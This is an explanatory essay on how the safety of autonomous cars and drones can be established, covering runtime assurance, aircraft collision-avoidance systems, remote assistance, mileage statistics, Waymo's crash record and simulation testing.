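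A good map can even make a car less likely to believe its own sensors. Suppose the map shows no stop sign at a junction, and such entries are right 99.9 per cent of the time. The camera's detector reports 95 per cent of real stop signs and raises a false alarm at 1 per cent of junctions without one. If it now reports a sign,

P(sign | report) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

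An agent should stop for a reported new stop sign even if the report is probably wrong, because missing a real sign could kill someone and an unnecessary stop takes only a few seconds. It should also report the mismatch with its map, so that the operator can check the junction and correct the map for the whole fleet. Some changes happen too quickly for such reports to help. The crane that Amazon's drones hit in Arizona went up within about an hour of the last scan, and no vehicle had encountered it before then.

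### One network or several modules?

Engineers can also choose how to divide the work inside the agent. In a *modular* design, separate programs handle perception, prediction and planning, and each passes a fixed kind of information to the next, such as a list of objects with their positions and speeds. In an *end-to-end* design, engineers train a single neural network to turn sensor data into a path or steering commands.

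Sifakis and Harel propose a hybrid design that uses neural networks for perception and explicit models for decisions. Engineers could then prove that the decision-making is correct if perception is correct, which Sifakis and Harel call "relative verification". They find both traditional engineering and end-to-end learning inadequate. Traditional methods assume that engineers can state the requirements at the start and divide them among the components, which is unrealistic when the surroundings are so unpredictable. An end-to-end network avoids that problem, but nobody can explain its decisions well enough to validate them rigorously.

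That proviso failed in the Cruise crash, when the software misclassified the collision. But a hybrid at least tells engineers which assumption to test.

Developers of end-to-end systems argue that the boundaries between modules cause errors. Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia wrote in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) that a network trained as a whole adjusts all its parts to improve the driving, rather than to meet intermediate targets people have picked, such as lane detection. Suppose a woman at the kerb turns her head towards the traffic. If the perception module passes on only her position and speed, the planner never receives the best clue that she is about to cross. End-to-end training can preserve that clue if it helps the car drive well.

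Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, also argued in October 2025 that engineers find it very hard to write down human judgements, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane, but that a network can learn them from examples of people driving. Engineers then don't have to choose weights for every pair of goals, but nobody can read the weights afterwards. When Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses, engineers traced the fault to a specific software change and reversed the order of two goals. With a single network, they might have had to retrain it and check whether the new version had lost some other skill.

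Recent designs have not all followed the gradual shift from end-to-end to modular that Sifakis describes in his 2026 paper. Tesla moved toward an end-to-end design in 2024, when it replaced more than 300,000 lines of handwritten code for city driving with one network. Waymo, which Sifakis and Harel classed as end-to-end in 2023, described something closer to a hybrid in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo trains a large model as a whole, but the model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads. One part combines sensor data for quick reactions, a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, and a separate layer checks the proposed path.

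A *vision-language-action model* produces both text and driving actions. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, published in 2025, takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and outputs a path. Nvidia reported that planning accuracy in difficult cases was up to 12 per cent better than with a version that produced only paths. One pass took 99 milliseconds in a test vehicle, just within the tenth of a second that Sifakis and Harel allow for a cycle. The explanations are useful to engineers, but a plausible explanation may not describe what actually caused the model to choose the path.

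For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, Nvidia announced an end-to-end system that runs alongside a conventional one, which acts as a safeguard. The companies' own descriptions don't establish which design is safest, but they suggest that even developers who favour large networks want a simpler system to check them.

### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers call this kind of check *runtime assurance*, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. It works as follows:

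1. An *untrusted controller*, which may be a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A *trusted monitor* checks whether the vehicle could still be kept safe after that action.
3. If so, a *switch* lets the action through. If not, it hands control to a *trusted controller*.
4. The trusted controller does something simple that engineers have verified, such as braking to a stop.
5. Once the danger is over, the switch may return control to the untrusted controller.

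The monitor has to act before the vehicle breaks a safety rule. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller could prevent the crash. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term *recovery region* for the states from which the trusted controller can always keep the vehicle safe. The monitor has to switch to that controller while the vehicle is still in this region.

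For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, we can work out where the region ends. Let v be the car's speed, T the time between two checks by the monitor, ρ the time from the switch until the brakes take full effect, and b the deceleration. The car may travel a distance vT before the next check and vρ before it starts to slow down. Braking from speed v then takes v²/2b. The monitor can therefore leave the untrusted controller in charge only while the distance to the obstacle, d, satisfies

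d > v(T + ρ) + v²/2b

At 72 kilometres an hour (20 metres per second), with checks every tenth of a second and a delay of half a second, the car travels up to 12 metres before it starts braking. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 33.3 metres, so the limit is about 45 metres. The formula assumes that the car does not accelerate during the delay. If it might, the distance has to be longer, as in the RSS formula.

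The choice of b matters. On a wet road, the car may brake at only 4 metres per second squared, which raises the limit to 62 metres. If the monitor still uses the dry-road figure and switches at 45 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 40 kilometres an hour.

Always assuming a wet road would make the monitor interfere with normal driving. Suppose the untrusted controller is slowing gently, at 3 metres per second squared, to stop 1.5 metres behind a queue. The monitor never intervenes if it uses the dry-road figure, but with the wet-road figure it triggers unnecessary emergency braking when the car has slowed to about 40 kilometres an hour, which the driver behind may not expect.

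Handing control back can also cause trouble. If the switch does this as soon as the car is inside the limit, the untrusted controller may immediately cross it again, and the car alternates between braking and accelerating, which is called *chattering*. Hobbs and colleagues suggest keeping the trusted controller in charge until a separate release condition is met, or using a filter that changes the proposed action only as much as safety requires. They say such filters remove chattering but need more computation. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues instead list chattering among the drawbacks of filters. They propose several trusted controllers, with a safe region that the system recalculates as conditions change, so that the untrusted controller can stay in charge more often.

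Runtime assurance is attractive because the proof covers only the simple parts, so engineers can retrain the main network every week without repeating the proof. But the monitor enforces only the rules written for it. A collision monitor would have let Waymo's cars pass the school buses, because the cars did not hit anything. Such a monitor also needs the obstacle's location. A monitor in Uber's car that relied on the same object classifications as the planner would probably have failed to recognize the woman too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies runtime assurance to perception, pairing the neural network with a simpler method that does not use machine learning.

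### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is an example of runtime assurance in regular use, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. High-speed turns can make pilots lose consciousness or their sense of direction. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

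Auto GCAS continually compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to come within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out in a turn, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

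Its designers put preventing collisions last among three priorities, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues explain that pilots would not otherwise have accepted the system. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers therefore needed to know how late it could act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers counted a recovery as a nuisance unless it started within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an F-16 covers about 300 metres in that time.

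Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, and the company was still giving those totals in December 2026, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of deaths from ground collisions. The count of saves can't confirm that estimate because it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. Most of the saves are probably real, though, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance of recovering in time. The US Navy also plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

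A driverless car is much harder to protect in this way. The ground doesn't move and has been accurately mapped, and a diving jet can nearly always pull up safely. A car has no direction that is nearly always safe. Pulling over is usually sensible, but the Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman underneath it while pulling over. Auto GCAS also switches off during landing and refuelling, when a pull-up could be dangerous, whereas a car in a city is close to other objects nearly all the time.

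### Avoiding other aircraft

Unlike the ground, another aircraft can turn or climb, so its path is uncertain. The ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems, developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, is designed to handle this uncertainty. Mykel Kochenderfer, Jessica Holland and James Chryssanthacopoulos explained the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012). Earlier systems mostly projected both aircraft along straight lines and applied handwritten rules. ACAS X treats the encounter as a decision problem with probabilities and numerical penalties, and its designers solve most of that problem before takeoff.

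The version for airliners describes an encounter by the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are close horizontally, and any advice already given. A model gives the probability of each change in the next second, including random climbs by the intruder and a slow response by the pilot. The designers assign a large cost to a near-collision and small costs to alerts and to changes of advice. A program then works backwards from the moment of closest approach and calculates the expected cost J of giving advice a in state s:

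J(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min J(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the minimum is the cost of the best advice in that state. The results go into a large table that the aircraft carries.

In flight, the sensors never give the exact state, so the system averages the table's penalties over the states consistent with their readings. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a near-collision and 5 for an alert, and the intruder may be well above the aircraft or level with it.

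| Advice | Cost if the intruder is well above | Cost if it is level |
|---|---|---|
| None for now | 1 | 300 |
| Descend | 5.1 | 25 |

If there is a 20 per cent chance that the intruder is level, the average penalty is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 300 = 60.8 without advice and about 9.1 with it, so the system advises the pilot to descend. At a 1 per cent chance, the penalties are about 4.0 and 5.3, so the system gives no advice. The threshold is about 1.5 per cent, so a very unlikely danger can justify an alert if its probability is above that level.

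The averaging is an approximation that assumes the system will know the exact state one second later, so it gives no credit to an action for gathering information. The designers use it to avoid solving a full POMDP, which would be far too large.

The version for larger drones, ACAS Xu, can also advise turns, because many drones climb too slowly to escape vertically. A drone can follow the advice without waiting for a pilot. Another version, ACAS sXu, is for small drones. All the versions depend on the model of how intruders behave, so the advice may come too late if real aircraft manoeuvre more sharply than the model allows. The airliner version is also not designed to avoid a crane, which broadcasts no position.

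### Asking a person for help

When none of these measures resolves a situation, a vehicle can request help from a person. In *remote assistance*, office staff answer a question or suggest a path while the car remains in control. In remote driving, a person steers the car from a distance instead. Tesla's staff can drive a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo told the senator that it had never used remote driving. Some of its staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, but Waymo says this has happened only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

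Remote assistance suits a car waiting behind a fallen tree, but it is too slow when a child runs out in front of the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A question sent abroad and its answer therefore take half a second in total to travel. In that time, a car at 50 kilometres an hour moves 7 metres. If the assistant then takes three seconds to look and decide, the car moves another 42 metres.

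It is hard to tell how often robotaxis need this help. Markey's office asked seven companies in 2026, and all refused to say. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time, or 11,760 staff hours a week, for over 400,000 weekly rides. The assistants could therefore spend at most about 1.8 minutes per ride on average, even if they were never idle. Cruise, whose service has since ended, said in November 2023 that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time, with four to five miles between requests.

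Markey's office argues that frequent requests for help undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. The requests do show that the cars can't yet manage alone, but a car that often requests help may be safer than one that rarely detects when it needs it. The quality of the answers matters more than the frequency of the requests. The companies say that their cars ignore dangerous advice, yet the Waymo car in Austin accepted a wrong answer and passed a school bus. A car requests help when it can't resolve a situation confidently, so it has little basis for rejecting the reply. Designers could have the car act immediately on answers that make it more cautious, but require a second confirmation for answers that make it less cautious. That would take more staff time, which was already scarce during the San Francisco power cut.

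Handing control to a person inside the car avoids the transmission delay, but the person needs time to understand the situation. Sifakis and Harel add that the car must be in a state that a human can control at the handover. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at 70 miles an hour when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, in which the car would travel about 60 to 800 metres.

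People would probably respond faster in an emergency, but they might grab the wheel before they understood the traffic. A handover works best for something the car can anticipate, such as the end of a motorway. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. Some of the drivers in the simulator would have missed that deadline. A level 3 car therefore has to be able to stop safely by itself, and this requirement is much of what makes a level 4 car hard to build.

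## How many miles or flights would show that a system is safe?

No design described so far comes with a proof that the whole vehicle is safe, so the most direct evidence is a long record of driving without serious accidents. How long the record must be depends on how rare such accidents are.

Suppose a car has the same small chance r of a fatal accident in every mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). If that probability is below 5 per cent, n clean miles would be a surprising result for such a car. The borderline case is

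e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

After n miles with no failures, a company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 95 per cent means that a car with a true failure rate of 3/n or higher would complete n miles without a failure at most one time in 20.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need twelve and a half years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to about 580 million.

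All this would show only that the cars are no worse than the average driver. To measure their death rate to within 20 per cent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before a company releases its cars. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) sets a stricter limit of 7.1 failures per billion miles, doubles the required mileage as a safety margin, and arrives at 844 million miles.

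Sifakis wants safety-critical tasks to fail no more than about 10⁻⁸ times per hour of operation. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 3.4 years for 10,000 machines running continuously. At 25 miles an hour, human driving has a death rate of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a failure means a death, that is 27 times the target rate.

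Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing also could not establish the failure rates expected of aircraft software. To demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, a single computer would have to run for about 340,000 years. They also considered running several separately written programs side by side, but this helps only if the programs fail independently, and confirming that at such low rates would take just as much testing.

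### What the count assumes

The rule of three assumes that the same car drove all n miles in the same conditions, which is rarely true. Developers keep changing the software, and a new release can bring new faults, as happened when Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's driverless total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million, an increase of something like 16 million miles a month. If a release lasted a month and nobody died, its record would show only that its death rate was below 19 per 100 million miles, about 17 times the national figure.

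Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool data from different versions of a safety technology, and that recent miles make up most of its total. It uses separate checks before release to decide whether each new version is ready.

Easy routes can also make a system look safer than it is. A car that is as dangerous as a human driver on every road, but stays on roads with half the average risk, will have half the average accident rate. Conditions change as a company expands. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow, so the miles driven there are poor evidence of how safe its cars would be in a snowy city. A clean record shows little about rare events that the fleet has not yet encountered.

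### Credit for earlier evidence

Engineers usually know something about a car before they count its miles, from track tests or from a similar model. Bayesian statistics allows them to use this knowledge. In the simplest version, the earlier evidence counts as a credit of m failure-free miles, and after n more of them the probability that the failure rate is below r is

1 − e^(−r(m + n))

Suppose the engineers are already 80 per cent sure that the car's death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. That belief is equivalent to having already driven about 148 million miles, so they would need 127 million more to be 95 per cent sure.

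The saving depends on whether the 80 per cent was justified. If the earlier tests left out flooded roads, or used software that the company has since replaced, the engineers may not be justified in counting those tests at all. The 127 million miles would then support only 75 per cent confidence.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that, for very strict targets, almost all the confidence has to come from very good reasons engineers had to trust the system before they switched it on. If a system has run for t hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about one in two. A year of perfect operation is therefore weak evidence about the next ten thousand years.

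### Waymo's record

Waymo has the best public record of driverless operation. In September 2026 it announced results covering the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel in five metropolitan areas through the end of June. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their argument still stands because it concerned evidence gathered before release, and Waymo drove most of these miles while carrying passengers.

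The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights this benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32 per cent of them are never reported to the police. Both the Waymo and human figures include crashes regardless of fault.

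| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes and exclude any uncertainty in the human benchmark, so the real uncertainty is larger.

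Waymo's researchers produced these figures, but their method has passed peer review. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo applied it to 56.7 million miles of driving in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (2025), published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes.

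The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has been submitted to a journal, compares robotaxis' crashes with human drivers' crashes from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, whereas human drivers leave many real crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent.

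Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (interval 60 to 75 per cent). Its rate of crashes that injured someone was 81 per cent lower (68 to 89 per cent).

The results for single cities and types of crash are much less certain. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human one in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 3 per cent higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent above the human one, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62 per cent lower to more than three times as high. Waymo's own figures for its later and much larger total show 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the benchmark.

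### Are there enough miles for a claim about deaths?

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small to give a statistically significant result. Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a rough check. Human drivers in the areas they studied were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is higher than Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 partly because it counts each vehicle in a crash, while theirs counts deaths. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles but two involvements, or one per 100 miles.

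At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its fatal crash rate is lower than the human rate, a fleet needs about 136 million miles with no fatal crash, 215 million with one or 285 million with two.

At least two fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the others. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe died after running into the back of a Waymo. Neither crash suggests that the Waymo drove badly, but both count because the human figure also includes blameless drivers. With two fatal crashes, Waymo needed 285 million miles and had driven slightly fewer. A somewhat different benchmark could reverse that result, so no separate claim about deaths is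 secure yet in either direction.

The figures for serious injuries are encouraging, but they can serve as a proxy for deaths only if Waymo's serious crashes are fatal about as often as those of human drivers. Judging by the two benchmarks, about one in ten serious crashes involving human drivers is fatal. Three crashes are far too few to establish the proportion for Waymo.

### Disputes about the comparison

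The average human driver may be too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues say that crashing less often than this average does not make a robotaxi "safe". Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but "still an unlivable standard". Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It also says that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate per mile.

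A study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*, covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent in a stricter comparison with people driving recent cars that have modern driver assistance. Some of those drivers may also have been drunk or distracted, so the study answers only part of the objection.

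Robotaxis also drive many miles empty, with no occupants who could be injured. In the IIHS study, 48 per cent of the Waymo cars in the driverless crashes were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured how this affects injury rates in the more severe crashes of driverless cars from all companies. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of these crashes, compared with 66 per cent of similar crashes involving human drivers. When the robotaxi had passengers, the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars.

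Waymo points out that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The similar reduction in airbag crashes supports this. We can also correct roughly for empty cars. If full cars raised Waymo's injury crashes in the same proportion as in Jang's data (from 28 to 44), the total would rise from 183 to about 285, which is still 72 per cent below the benchmark.

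The choice of benchmark has a larger effect. For San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where its cars drive and the IIHS researchers used the whole urban area. Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, but it makes the headline reduction depend heavily on an adjustment. Against the lower IIHS figure for all cities, 1.49, Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would be 55 per cent lower instead of 82. That comparison probably understates Waymo's reduction, because the IIHS figure leaves out unreported injuries. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that dividing crashes by miles is not enough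 unless the benchmark also matches the place and the operating conditions.

Crash comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers leave out some harm. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how, about two minutes later, an SUV tried to get around the Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car. Police data also leave out human-driven cars that weren't touched, so the same rule applies to both, but robotaxis may stop in dangerous places more often than people do. The comparisons also leave out harm that doesn't involve a crash, such as delaying an ambulance.

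Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When a Waymo made a mistake, it was nearly always being too cautious. But Waymo wrote the crash reports, and Jang found that companies' reports can mislead. When he used a language model to read the companies' descriptions, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the robotaxi was the striking vehicle, according to the recorded points of contact.

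A weaker objection is that Waymo has driven too little. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, notes that Waymo's miles are a tiny fraction of the roughly 3.2 trillion that Americans drive each year (reported in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026)). That fraction matters little for statistical certainty, which depends on how many crashes Waymo would be expected to have and how far its actual count differs from that. Three serious crashes where 58 were expected would be very unlikely to be luck, even if Americans drove ten times as much. The objection is stronger for deaths, because only about six would be expected.

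### Other robotaxi companies

No comparable estimate exists for any other American operator. Companies have to report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, so their crash rates can't be known, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. For example, nobody can tell whether Cruise or Zoox had the safer cars from 2021 to 2024, when Cruise had 50 crashes that the researchers thought might have been reported to the police and Zoox had 10, including those with a supervisor on board.

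Jang tested whether robotaxis have the same mix of crashes as human drivers, which can be done without knowing mileage. In rear-end collisions, human drivers hit another vehicle as often as they are hit. Driverless cars hit another vehicle only 0.12 times for each time they were hit, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23. Without the dominant operator, the ratio was 0.14, but the interval widened to 0 to 0.45 because so few crashes remained.

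This suggests that the other companies' cars also seldom run into the vehicle ahead, but it isn't evidence that they crash less overall. If a robotaxi braked sharply for no reason, other drivers would hit it more often and its ratio would improve. Jang saw no sign of this bias in the data, but the ratio can make it hard to distinguish a car that drives safely from one that causes other drivers to hit it.

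The federal data can also make Waymo's results look like those of the whole industry. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only the crashes marked "none" gets 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

### Drones

Much less public data exists for delivery drones. Zipline announced in April 2024 that it had completed a million commercial deliveries and flown more than 70 million miles. If nobody had died because of those flights, the rule of three would put the death rate below 4.3 per 100 million miles, a limit about four times the death rate on American roads. At 60 miles an hour, those flights would total a little over a million hours, while Sifakis's target requires 300 million.

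Amazon's drones crashed twice in Oregon in 2024 and twice in Arizona in 2025, but a crash rate can't be calculated without the number of flights. The general US rules for small drones require operators to report an accident only if it seriously injures someone, knocks someone unconscious or does more than $500 of damage to other people's property, so official figures can leave out a drone that falls into an empty field. No authority appears to publish flight hours for delivery drones. The US Air Force publishes accidents per 100,000 flight hours for its larger military drones, but pilots fly those remotely, so those rates don't apply to autonomous delivery.

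Even complete figures for delivery drones would lack an obvious human benchmark. A robotaxi replaces a person driving a car on the same street, but a drone might replace a van, and the comparison then depends heavily on the unit. Suppose a van drives 50 miles to deliver 100 parcels, or half a mile per parcel, while a drone flies 5 miles for each one. If the two were equally dangerous per mile, the drone would be ten times as dangerous per parcel. The danger also depends on how many people are below, so a good record over farmland would not show that the same drone is safe over a crowded city.

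### How this record bears on Sifakis's pessimism

Waymo's record is far too short to test Sifakis's statement that AI components can't currently reach 10⁻⁸ failures an hour. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours. Even with no failures, that would only support a claim that the rate is at most 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is 28 times the target. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo would need more than 35 years to reach the 300 million failure-free hours needed to support the target. Waymo can be much safer than human drivers and still miss the target, because human drivers miss it by more.

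Sifakis also says that predictions of fully autonomous vehicles by 2020 were completely wrong. Waymo's success doesn't contradict this, because its cars operate at level 4, within limited areas and with help available from remote staff. IIHS notes that no level 5 vehicle exists.

Sifakis claims that today's AI agents offer only low-reliability services, mostly in digital worlds, and that they "fail when faced with the dynamic unpredictability of the physical world". This is too strong if it includes robotaxis, which his framework treats as agents. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles among pedestrians, cyclists and careless drivers, and both the company and an independent institute find that they crash much less often than people do. Sifakis could fairly reply that the cars rely on maps, restricted areas and human help, but they would still be coping with an unpredictable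 physical world.

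## Can simulation and formal proof supply the missing evidence?

In a simulator, engineers can stage a million near-collisions before any car goes on the road, without endangering anyone. A mathematical proof could cover every situation that fits its assumptions. Sifakis and Harel consider simulation and testing the only feasible way to assess a whole autonomous system, because traditional methods based on mathematical models can't cope with its complexity.

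### The simulation loop

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe a test environment made of three programs: a scenario generator, a simulator and a monitor, which testers call an oracle. They work in a loop:

1. The generator chooses a road layout and the starting position, speed and route of each vehicle.
2. The simulator gives the driving software its view of the scene.
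3. The software computes its next move. The simulator then moves every vehicle, updates the scene and returns to step 2 until the run ends.
4. The monitor checks the recorded run against a list of rules, such as never stopping inside a junction, and reports any violation.
5. The generator uses the verdicts to choose the next cases, for example by adding more where a pass turns into a failure.

If the simulator produces artificial camera images and lidar points for the view in step 2, the test includes perception. If it instead supplies a list of objects with their exact positions, the test covers only the decisions that follow perception. Lists take much less work to produce, and they make failures easier to diagnose because the software can't have misidentified anything.

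### What is a simulated mile worth?

Waymo had driven 10 billion miles in simulation by 2019. Li and colleagues don't find such totals a convincing argument for safety unless the company explains how the simulated miles relate to real situations and how many of those situations they cover. A simulator with no randomness gives the same result every time it runs the same scene, so rerunning the scene increases the mileage without providing new evidence.

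Counting different situations is more useful, but their number grows quickly. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) separates the *static* part of a scenario, such as the road layout, from the *dynamic* part, which is how everyone moves. Every layout needs its own set of movements, so the numbers multiply. With 100 layouts and three other road users, each with 10 possible positions and 10 possible speeds, there would be 100 million scenarios. At 20 seconds each, a thousand computers running in real time would need 23 days to simulate them all. With a fourth road user, they would need more than six years.

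Testing on random routes leaves large gaps in coverage. The ten maps built into Carla, a widely used open simulator, contain only two roundabouts in total, so a car on random routes will seldom meet one. Testers can instead list the basic road layouts and test each one. They can also leave out most of the traffic, on the grounds that a car's safety at a junction depends mainly on the vehicle ahead and on any vehicle whose path crosses its own. This makes the problem manageable, but the results depend on whether the omitted road users are in fact irrelevant. A car in the next lane can matter, as when one in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom a Cruise robotaxi then ran over.

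### Making crashes frequent

Another way to save effort is *importance sampling*, which makes dangerous events more common in the simulator and then corrects the results for the change. Suppose another driver cuts in front of the car once every 10,000 kilometres, and the car crashes in one of every 100 cut-ins. The crash rate is then one per million kilometres. To measure it to within about 10 per cent, engineers need about 100 crashes, which takes 100 million kilometres of ordinary simulated traffic.

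Now suppose the simulator produces a cut-in in every second kilometre. In 20,000 kilometres there are 10,000 cut-ins and about 100 crashes. Each crash counts only as a fraction of a real one, given by the real probability of a cut-in divided by the simulated probability:

weight = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

The estimated rate is therefore

100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001 crashes per kilometre

This is the correct answer, and it took 5,000 times less driving.

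The correction depends on knowing how often drivers really cut in. If they cut in twice as often as the engineers assumed, the estimate will be half the true crash rate however long the simulation runs. The estimate also omits dangers that the generator never produces. If the car would crash into fallen cargo once in a million kilometres, and the simulated roads have no fallen cargo, the true crash rate is double the estimate.

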